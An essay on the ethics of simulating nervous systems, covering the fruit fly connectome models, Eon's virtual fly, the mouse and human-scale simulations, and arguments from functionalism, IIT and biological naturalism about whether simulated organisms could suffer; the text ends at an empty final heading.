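# Should science refrain from simulating complex organisms?

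## What it means to simulate an organism, and how far it has gone

Neuroscientists and a few companies are building computer simulations of whole nervous systems. They have working models of the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and some hope to simulate those of mice and eventually people. Those who think science should refrain from simulating complex organisms rely mainly on the precautionary argument that a real chance of causing suffering is reason enough to hold back or take protective steps. They add that a computer can run the same animal thousands of times, which could multiply any suffering. People who want to go ahead point to what the research could teach about brains and their diseases. Some also argue that curious people will do the work whatever ethicists think, so refraining is pointless or nobody is obliged to refrain. This is called the inevitability argument. Proposals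 for restraint range from limits on particular experiments to a moratorium, an agreed suspension of a kind of research for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

### The terms

A computer simulation calculates how a modelled system changes over time, at any level of detail. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the causal workings of a particular brain or organism, not only some of its behaviour. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) illustrates the difference with a laptop emulating a Nintendo 64. The emulator recreates the logic of the console's hardware, so every game behaves as it did on the original. A weather simulation, by contrast, uses approximations coarser than the real atmosphere, so it is useful for next week but useless much further ahead.

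The word "simulation" has a narrow and a broad sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, uses it only for models that match a system's outputs without reproducing what causes them. The broad sense also includes emulations, which do reproduce those causes, though very few simulations are emulations. A simulated organism is a simulated nervous system of either kind, usually with a simulated body and surroundings.

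A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. It shows the brain's wiring but not its activity. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices under an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice with software and a great deal of human checking.

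Fidelity is how much of the original organism's structure, activity and behaviour a simulation reproduces. Zanichelli and colleagues grade the fidelity of brain models separately on several measures, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to change, and the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. They found no model that does well on all of these measures.

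Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog and not just its owner. People who worry about simulated organisms often assume that anything sentient has moral status, and then ask whether a computer process could be sentient. Functionalists think it could, because they hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and what it does, not on what it is made of.

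"Large-scale" simulation can mean simulating one very big brain, with millions or billions of neurons. It can also mean simulating a small brain many times, either in parallel or one run after another, or simulating a whole population or ecosystem of interacting organisms. A laboratory can do a lot of one and none of the others, so an objection to "large-scale simulation" needs to specify which it is about.

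### What a connectome simulation computes

The fruit fly is the best example of how a wiring map becomes a running program. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of an adult fly's brain with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Every model neuron follows the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire.

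The state of a neuron is its voltage *v*, the electrical potential across its membrane. Left alone, *v* rests at −52 millivolts (mV). Input pushes it up or down, and the effect leaks away again. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it ignores input for 2.2 milliseconds (ms). Between spikes, two equations hold:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

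d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *V*rest is the resting voltage and *g* is the input still acting on the neuron, in millivolts. The constant *T*, 20 ms, sets how sluggishly the voltage follows the input, and *τ*, 5 ms, sets how quickly the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps 1.8 ms later by a weight *w*:

*w* = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign is +1 if the upstream neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took it from software predictions of the chemical transmitter each neuron releases. Shiu and colleagues set the model's only free parameter, the 0.275 mV, so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second produced roughly 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (proboscis). Everything else came from earlier measurements and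 models.

Take a resting neuron that receives 200 synapses from one excitatory partner. A single spike from the partner adds 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV to *g*. In coarse steps of one millisecond, each step raises the voltage by a twentieth of the gap between *g* and the voltage's height above rest, then removes a fifth of *g*. The first step therefore adds 55/20 = 2.75 mV, the second (44 − 2.75)/20 = 2.06 mV, and so on:

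| Time after input arrives | *g* (mV) | *v* (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 55.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 ms | 44.0 | −49.3 |
| 2 ms | 35.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 ms | 28.2 | −45.7 |
| 4 ms | 22.5 | −44.6 (above threshold: the neuron fires) |

If an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses on the same target fires at the same moment, it subtracts 27.5 mV, so *g* starts at 27.5 instead of 55. The voltage rises to about −47.5 mV over about nine milliseconds, then falls back without a spike. Solving the equations exactly shows that a single incoming spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Weaker connections can help make the neuron fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

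The program repeats this arithmetic for every neuron, and nothing in it learns. Shiu and colleagues left out the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical junctions between cells, and hormones, the slower chemical signals that change a fly's mood or appetite. They also set every neuron's baseline firing to zero, so the simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, and few neurons fire even then. When the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 times a second, 455 responded, which is under half a percent of the brain.

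Even so, the wiring carried a lot of information. With the real connection strengths, driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths among the connections, the same stimulation activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations. The model also led to a discovery about taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to weak salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, and when the team activated them with light in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to dilute sugar water.

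Most of its failures come from what it omits. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type named Phantom triggers feeding, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses feeding. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons have no baseline activity to silence.

Simulations of this small brain already involve scale in the sense of repetition. To find out which neurons feeding depends on, Shiu and colleagues silenced each of 200 neurons in turn, at eight levels of sugar stimulation. They ran each experiment as 30 simulations of one second, for a total of about 48,000 runs.

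### A brain model with a body attached

Philip Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. In March 2026 Eon released a video in which a virtual fly walks across sand, stops to clean its antennae, and eats a piece of banana while a cloud of dots representing its brain flickers beside it. The company's chief executive announced the result as Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, and called it "a real uploaded animal". Two days later a longer technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), laid out the mechanism. It is a loop:

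1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the software activates matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, which is Shiu's with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, runs for 15 ms.
3. The software reads the firing of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain down to the nerve cord. Two types named DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, antennal descending neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
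4. Separate controllers turn those few signals into movements of NeuroMechFly, an existing body model with 87 joints in a physics simulator. The body moves for 15 ms, which changes what it senses, and the loop begins again.

The controllers produce most of what a viewer notices. Engineers had trained them separately to imitate the gait of real flies, so the brain model supplies something like "forward" or "left" and does not coordinate the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that, and Eon's model contains none of them. Eon's staff also chose by hand how strongly a given neuron's firing should turn or speed up the body.

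*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script that grooms when there is dust, feeds when there is sugar and otherwise walks forward could have produced much the same video, so nobody can tell from the video how much the connectome contributed. The brain model may still have played a part, because Shiu and colleagues had tested its circuits for grooming and feeding against living flies in 2024.

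Eon lists many limits of its simulation. The neurons are simplified. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly reacts to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten. A model of the visual system runs alongside, but its activity is "decorative" and barely affects behaviour. The readout uses a handful of descending neurons, while a fly has more than a thousand. The 15 ms exchange may be too slow for some behaviours, and the body has no escape response yet. Eon also warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Andregg conceded in the announcement that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. In an interview for The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that this was not a full copy of a fly and preferred the term "embodied model".

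By the definitions above, Eon built a simulated organism, not an emulation. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading is a matter of degree. By that standard, the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses some anatomical wiring, so the word becomes too broad to be very informative.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

Andregg announced "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly, and a 95% figure has also circulated widely. Both figures appear to describe the 2024 brain model, which had no body.

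The 91% matches a result in Shiu and colleagues' paper. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91% agreed. Most were simple predictions about particular cells in the feeding and grooming circuits, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar, or whether silencing it makes the fly extend its proboscis to water less often. Excluding one large experiment, agreement falls to 84%.

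That large experiment is probably where the 95% comes from. The team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and noted whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted lifting for 11 types, and 10 of those predictions were correct. It had predicted no lifting for the other 95, and 91 of those were correct. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95%. The link is an inference, but it fits a post by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which attributes 95% accuracy in predicting "motor behavior" to the 2024 model.

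The score makes the model look slightly better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis in real flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is more informative that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm, which is impressive for such a simple model.

Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* then changed the figure's meaning, presenting it as the accuracy with which virtual neurons match the firing of neurons in an actual fly brain. Shiu and colleagues had cautioned that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right. Eon's technical post gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly.

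### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation is faithful to the organism. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed this in *The digital sphinx* (2026), which the journal eLife published together with its reviews. They connected a simulated nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fruit fly.

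The team simulated the worm's 302 neurons from its connectome and kept the connections fixed. They randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly body, which measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk, and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained only that network, using deep reinforcement learning. The network produced movements, received a score for how closely they matched recordings of real walking flies, and was adjusted to score higher.

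The chimera walked, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without being faithful to the biology, since the trained network can generate the behaviour from almost any rhythmic input.

The eLife reviewers agreed with the warning but found the experiment thin. One asked for an obvious control, which was to shuffle the worm's wiring or replace it with a random network and see whether the fly still walks. Brunton's team had asserted that it would but had not tested this. Another reviewer doubted that the result was as meaningless as the team maintained. Walking and crawling are both rhythmic, so the network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. This reviewer suspected it would be harder to get a worm's connectome to support something like visual navigation.

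The criticism applies only partly to Eon's fly. Eon says that people set the link between brain and body by hand rather than training it, though The Transmitter reported that the company had used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly, and that nobody could rule this out without published details. Shiu and colleagues did run a control of this kind on the 2024 brain model by shuffling its weights, and the model passed. There is therefore good evidence that a fly's wiring matters for the brain model's two circuits, but almost none that it matters for the virtual animal in the video.

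People tend to judge whether an animal feels anything by watching what it does. This is unreliable for simulated organisms, because an engineer can train the body to produce the behaviour regardless of what simulated brain is connected to it.

### From the worm to the human brain

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Most extensive simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in about ten individuals | Nervous system with a body, basic behaviours |
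| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain; about 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete, in both sexes | Whole brain, simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, checking unfinished | Cortex only, almost ten million detailed neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | 86 billion simplified neurons, estimated wiring |

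Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, but forty years later there is still no emulation of the worm. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes this to a lack of recordings of neural activity. The wiring doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers also need to record the neurons at work. They have recorded about half of them at once, for a few minutes, in a worm held still. When the worm can crawl, they capture less than a third, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow.

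*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, maps the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, with 125 million synaptic connections, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the number of neurons at about 166,700. For simulation, the most important part of the map is the nerve cord, which Eon had to replace with ready-made controllers. A future model could in principle follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the legs. The connectome is still only a map, though. Hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations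 with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Its neurons are more detailed than the fly model's. Each is a branching tree of many compartments, and the program tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in every compartment, whereas the fly model has a single voltage for the whole cell. But the fly model's wiring was measured, and nobody has mapped a mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team inferred the wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The researchers presented the mouse simulation as proof that the computation is feasible and as a tool for studying how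 seizures or Alzheimer's damage might spread. It has no body, and the published footage shows the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, says the long-term goal is to model whole brains, eventually including human ones.

Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI scans can't show individual cells. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation has more neurons than any other simulated brain, but it is much less faithful to a real brain than the fly simulation is.

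### Data, cost and time

According to Schons, an emulation would need at least the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells, modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle, followed by hardware and algorithms.

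Recording neural activity is the hardest part. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once, and no one has done that in any animal. The closest recordings capture about 80% of the neurons in larval zebrafish, which are tiny and transparent, but they are too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, the best optical methods record about a million neurons some 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording would need to sample all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. If they are right, anyone emulating a mouse or human brain would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

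The outlook for mapping is better, since the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons estimates that $1 billion would pay for a whole mouse connectome at $10 a neuron, or a human one at one cent a neuron. New software that corrects tracing errors has removed much of the human checking that used to account for most of the cost.

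*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a complete emulation project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, about $1 billion or more for a mouse, and $10 billion or more for a human. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years, a convincing mouse in the 2030s, and a first human brain by the late 2040s. But the costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. In May 2026 the Allen Institute repeated the estimate for the fly and the fish and put human emulation a few decades away. These forecasts share a source, since Schons led the survey project and Shiu and Arkhipov are among the survey's authors. They all work in the field and hope to draw talent and money into it, so the dates are better read as what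 insiders consider achievable with generous funding.

The larval zebrafish may come first. Google's connectomics team and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and wiring from the same animal, a pairing modellers have lacked. Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that a fully checked map of the zebrafish brain was on its way.

Running a finished model would take far fewer resources than building one. Schons calculates that consumer gaming hardware can already run a network the size of a fly's brain. With the simplest kind of model neuron, a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000, roughly the number in a large data centre.

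## Whether a simulated animal could feel anything

If 20 graphics processors could one day run a mouse's brain, it matters greatly whether the simulated mouse would feel anything. Functionalists think it could. On their view, a mouse's state is pain because of the role it fills: injury causes it, and it makes the mouse guard the wound and learn to avoid whatever hurt it. A faithful enough emulation of that mouse would have a state that fills the same role, so it would be in pain too. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept the human version of this argument. They hold that sufficiently high-fidelity emulations of human brains would be conscious, meaning that they would have some kind of experience. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, but functionalists have no reason to treat it differently.

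The conclusion follows easily if organisation is all that counts. The dispute is over whether it is.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument that organisation is enough for feeling comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a person with toothache, one by one, with tiny chips until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip takes the same inputs and sends the same outputs at the same times as the neuron it replaces. The neighbouring neurons get exactly the signals they would have got anyway, so the person goes on wincing and complaining.

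The toothache may have vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, but then a whole experience depended on one cell among 86 billion. It may have faded, in which case the person at some point had half a toothache while sincerely insisting that it was agony, even though nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Or it may never have changed, which Chalmers found the most plausible.

In another version, the surgeons build a silicon copy of one brain circuit and install a switch between the copy and the original. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch would change the person's experience back and forth without the person ever noticing. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think such cases make it hard to explain how an experience could change when nothing in the system is sensitive to the change.

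The argument is a little weaker for a mouse. A mouse whose neurons had been replaced with chips would still lick its wound, but it has no stated beliefs about its pain that could turn out to be absurdly wrong.

The story also has two gaps. First, it assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. Besides passing signals to their neighbours, neurons leak chemicals into the surrounding fluid, produce electric fields and burn energy. Second, the story ends with billions of chips connected like a brain, whereas a simulation is usually a program on general-purpose processors. Getting from one to the other takes a further swap, in which a single computer calculates what all the chips would have done. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on the thought experiment against theorists who say that a digitally simulated brain could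 not be conscious.

### The simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle made the most famous objection, which is that a computer simulation of a storm gets nothing wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of theories of consciousness, replies that whether a simulation of something is also a real instance of it depends on what is being simulated. A simulation reproduces a thing's pattern but not its material. A storm has to be made of wind and water, so a simulated storm is not a storm. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Searle's objection therefore succeeds only if feeling, like wetness, depends on the material, and the storm example doesn't show that it does.

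This reply is correct, but it only gets functionalists a draw. They still owe a reason to think that feeling is like adding.

Kanai and Ma try to specify what a simulation would need to be the real thing. A weather program represents a storm only because meteorologists read some of its numbers as pressure and others as temperature. To "realise" a brain's organisation, in Kanai and Ma's sense, a machine must have physical states of its own that correspond to the brain's states and cause one another in the same pattern. These states must also respond to interference as the brain's would, so that silencing a simulated neuron changes what happens next in the same way as silencing the real one.

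Their main result is that if consciousness depends entirely on this kind of causal organisation, then any machine that realises the organisation of a conscious brain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, so it does not prove that a simulated mouse could feel pain. It does show that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it can feel anything, and that a sceptic has to name what the simulation lacks, as two groups of sceptics have done.

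### Physical causes in the hardware

According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system constrain one another. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much of the system's influence on itself is lost when you split it into parts in the way that loses the least. A heap of sand has a Φ of about zero, while a network full of feedback loops can have a very high one.

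Ordinary processors score low on this measure because they fetch and carry out instructions one after another. The program might describe a brain full of loops, but the transistors running it interact in a much simpler way. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* with a network of four on-off units whose Φ is about 391. They designed a basic computer of 117 units that reproduces the network's output exactly but has a Φ below 6. They concluded that, if IIT is right, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly our neurons, without having our experience.

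Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer and the network reach their outputs by different internal steps, so a functionalist who cares about those steps wouldn't call the two equivalent. But this doesn't solve the problem, because Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, compared three small systems that go through equivalent sequences of internal states and found that these also differ in Φ and causal structure.

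Kanai and Ma instead question whether these calculations should treat pieces of hardware as the basic units. A unit could be some combination of hardware elements, and for a computer simulating a mouse brain, the simulated neurons might be more natural units. Under IIT, a system can be conscious only at the scale where its integration is greatest. Kanai and Ma don't assume this rule, which leaves open the possibility that a simulated mouse has experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever the chips are doing.

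They concede that they have no rule of their own for picking the right scale. This is a serious gap, because the choice of scale may determine whether the simulated mouse counts as a subject.

Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT for a different reason. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness. An emulated person with toothache would complain for the same reasons as the original, step by step, yet IIT implies that the complaint could be true of the original and false of the emulation. Supporters of IIT accept this because they distinguish what a system does from what it experiences, but functionalists see it as a reason to drop the theory.

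Even if IIT is right, some simulated organisms could be conscious. Under the theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine rather than the program, so the same mouse model might have almost no Φ on a standard processor and a lot on neuromorphic chips, which build artificial neurons and their feedback loops into the physical circuits.

### Living bodies

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In his theory, the brain keeps the body alive by constantly predicting the state of the heart, the gut, blood sugar and so on, and acting to hold them within safe limits. Feelings are how the animal experiences these predictions, and they steer it towards what it needs to survive. A simulated mouse has no blood sugar or other bodily state to regulate, so on this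 theory it would have no such feelings.

Seth also lists features of the brain that digital computation can perhaps only approximate, such as continuous electromagnetic fields, fine timing, and transmitters that drift freely between cells. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, describe a related proposal by Milinkovic and Aru. Engineers deliberately separate a digital computer's software from the physics of its chip, but in a brain, everything from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms is so tightly coupled that nobody could separate the computation from the chemistry.

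Kanai and Ma answer that if hormones, metabolism or the body matter, they belong in the specification of what to reproduce. A simulation that leaves them out then fails, and a better one includes them. But Kanai and Ma don't accept that living material is essential without an argument. Someone who thinks cells are essential should say what they contribute and why nothing else could contribute it.

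Seth could respond that simulated blood sugar doesn't keep anything alive, and that the computer runs on mains electricity whether or not the virtual mouse eats. A functionalist would reply that the mouse can starve in its own world, and that the process simulating its brain stops if it does. It's hard to see what experiment would decide between these views.

This denial excuses current research more than the others do, because today's models leave out nearly everything that matters on this view. It will be less reassuring later, because Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like, and an emulation of a whole mouse would be about as brain-like as a program can get.

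### Which animals feel anything in the first place

People often ask whether a simulated worm or fly could suffer as if that were one question. It combines a question about the animal with a question about the simulation:

P(the simulation feels) ≈ P(the animal feels) × P(the simulation keeps what made the animal feel, if it does feel)

Multiplying the probability that an animal feels something by the probability that a simulation preserves that feeling ignores the small chance that a simulation feels something when the original does not. Separating the two probabilities is useful because you can see which evidence would change the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that you are 95% sure mice feel pain, but give only a 5% chance that a simulation of the cortex alone preserves it. The chance that the simulation feels pain is then about 5%. If you are 10% sure that worms feel anything, and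 give a perfect worm emulation a 50% chance of preserving it, the result is also 5%. Learning more about worm behaviour could change the worm estimate a lot, but would not change the mouse estimate.

The evidence for feeling is best for mice. Chandaria and colleagues describe evidence in mammals that doesn't depend on how clever the animal is. Mammals share the brain circuits involved in human emotion. They have similar patterns of sleep and waking and respond similarly to anaesthetics. They react to pain, and stimulating matching regions deep in the brain produces matching emotional states in humans and other animals.

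Insects are a much harder case. Flies regulate their internal state, sense how much energy they have, and approach some things and avoid others. There is good evidence that their brains combine information, select what to attend to and hold some sort of model of their surroundings. But flies plausibly have no model of themselves and no way of monitoring their own thinking. Chandaria and colleagues put nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, with sponges among the animals people are least certain about. Nematodes move away from harmful chemicals, but so do bacteria, and few people think bacteria suffer.

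This ranking could partly reflect our own biases. Researchers look for consciousness by checking how similar animals are to humans, so they may miss animals that feel a great deal but aren't much like us.

The two probabilities in the formula are also linked. Most of the evidence that flies feel something concerns their bodies, such as the fact that they can die and must keep themselves going. Someone who finds that evidence persuasive probably holds a theory like Seth's, and should therefore doubt that a computer program could feel anything. Chandaria and colleagues illustrated this effect with a calculator, using made-up evidence, so its outputs are not estimates. When they moved most of the weight from theories about behaviour and computation to theories about living bodies, the fly's score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, while the score for a favourable reading of a language model, which has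 no body, fell from 0.79 to 0.10. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a high probability for flies from one theory by a high probability for simulations from another.

### What suffering requires

A conscious being doesn't necessarily suffer. Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, a paper that also proposes a moratorium on artificial consciousness, sets out four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

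- Consciousness: the system has experiences. A person under anaesthesia does not suffer.
- A self-model: the system has a conscious representation of itself, so a pain can seem to it to be its own.
- Negative valence: some of its experiences represent things going badly for it, and it wants them to stop. It need not understand what it wants.
- Transparency: the system does not experience its own representations as representations. Metzinger compares this to looking through a window and never at it. The pain just seems real, and the system cannot step back from it.

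Metzinger claims that all four conditions are necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient together. Metzinger would still give moral consideration to any system that meets all four. Even a rudimentary self-model would be grounds for caution, in Metzinger's view, because suffering can develop once a system has one.

The connectome fly in Eon's video, which has no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, probably fails at least two of the conditions. Nothing in the program keeps track of the fly as a whole, and even a living fly may lack a self-model. The virtual fly probably lacks negative valence too, because it never learns to avoid anything and has no lasting want that could go unmet. The brain model contains neurons that suppress feeding, which looks a bit like disgust, but they only quieten other neurons for a moment.

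Without an accepted theory of consciousness, nobody can rule out that the fly is conscious. But it isn't a promising candidate, because so little of its brain model is ever active. Considering transparency doesn't rule the fly out either, since any experiences it had would presumably seem simply real to it, because it can't examine how it produces them. Metzinger thinks the same is true of many simple animals.

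This verdict is weakest where it relies on the fly's lack of a self-model. A moment of pain may be bad even if the creature has no sense that the pain is its own. Metzinger's conditions would then be too strict, and the case that the fly doesn't suffer would rest mainly on its lack of valence. Learning and hunger are also among the missing features that modellers most want to add, so the fly may not stay this simple.

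If functionalism is true, a hypothetical emulation of a whole mouse, with its hormones, its ability to learn, and a good virtual body, would meet the same conditions as a living mouse. A living mouse probably meets all four. It keeps track of where its body is, which Metzinger regards as the basis of the simplest kind of self. It also has pain and fear, and it cannot think of its fear as only a representation.

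A partial emulation might be worse off than a complete one. Metzinger describes suffering as essentially a loss of control that the system cannot escape, and suggests that a self-model in danger of disintegrating may cause it. A detailed simulated mouse brain with a crude body, or none, could be in a similar condition. The Allen Institute's simulated cortex also has no body, but it lacks the regions beneath the cortex that help produce emotion in mammals, so it is hard to see what would produce unpleasant feelings.

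### Four hard cases

Suppose someone pauses a simulated mouse in the middle of a painful experience. The computer's memory still holds every number, but the simulation isn't running. For Kanai and Ma, a file containing a connectome is not conscious, because it isn't carrying out the brain's dynamics. The same seems true of a paused simulation, so the mouse feels nothing during the pause. When the simulation restarts, the pain continues from where it left off, and the mouse can't tell that time has passed. Bostrom and Shulman compare restarting an emulated person to waking someone from a coma. Simulations of this kind stop and start constantly. Eon's fly brain, for example, stops every 15 milliseconds to let the body move. If interruptions alone ruled out experience, no simulation of this kind could be conscious.

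It is more puzzling whether a laboratory that runs the same program twice with the same inputs causes twice as much pain. Bostrom and Shulman say it does, other things being equal, because the second run contains more experience of exactly the same quality. Kanai and Ma agree that two physically separate systems are two instances of the process, just as two very similar brains are two brains. The alternative is that an experience is a pattern, and that running the pattern again adds nothing. One troubling consequence is that once a simulated mouse had been through a painful experiment, anyone could repeat the run exactly without doing further harm. It would also mean that how much your own pain matters could depend on whether an exact copy of you exists somewhere else.

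Counting runs is also difficult because some computers do every calculation twice to catch errors, and it seems odd to say that such a machine contains two mice when it simulates one. Bostrom and Shulman apply their doubling claim only to independent implementations, but they don't say how independent the implementations must be. Laboratories can mostly avoid this problem because they rarely have a scientific reason to repeat a run exactly. A program with no randomness gives the same answer every time, and repeated runs normally differ in their random inputs or in what the experimenter changes.

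A toy example from Kanai and Ma shows how a recording differs from a working system. The system has two switches, *x* and *y*, each set to 0 or 1, and an input *u*. At every step, the new *x* is the old *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and *u* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The output is *x*. If both switches start at 0 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 after that, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A recording can display the same digits. But if someone sets *y* to 1 when the third digit appears, the working system's next output is 1 instead of 0, and it stays at 1 from then on. The recording still shows 0, 1, because it has no *y* to change and its digits do not cause one another. So on this view, replaying the saved activity of a suffering mouse doesn't make it suffer again, but running the program again might.

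If nobody interferes, the system and the recording show exactly the same digits, so it is unclear why what would have happened otherwise should matter to whether either feels anything. Kanai and Ma reply that what would have happened depends on parts that are active in the actual run. The working system reads *y* and rewrites it at every step, while a recording does neither. By this reasoning, backup machinery that stays idle during the run would not count.

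The last case is a brain model with its pain pathways removed. By Metzinger's conditions, a system without negative valence cannot suffer, but pain is only one kind of negative valence. A mouse can also be frightened, thirsty, short of breath or unable to get something it wants. Removing all of these states would leave an animal with very little motivation, and researchers could not use it to study much of what they care about. Deleting cells could also cause a bad state instead of preventing one, because some inhibitory neurons, probably including the fly's Phantom cells, act by silencing other inhibitory neurons.

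Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, consider whether a conscious system could avoid suffering by giving up transparency instead. Such a system would still register that things were going badly and act on it, but it would recognise its distress as a representation and so would not identify with it. They expect this to take more computation. The approach might suit a machine designed from scratch, but an emulated mouse that could do this would no longer be a faithful emulation.

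### What experts expect

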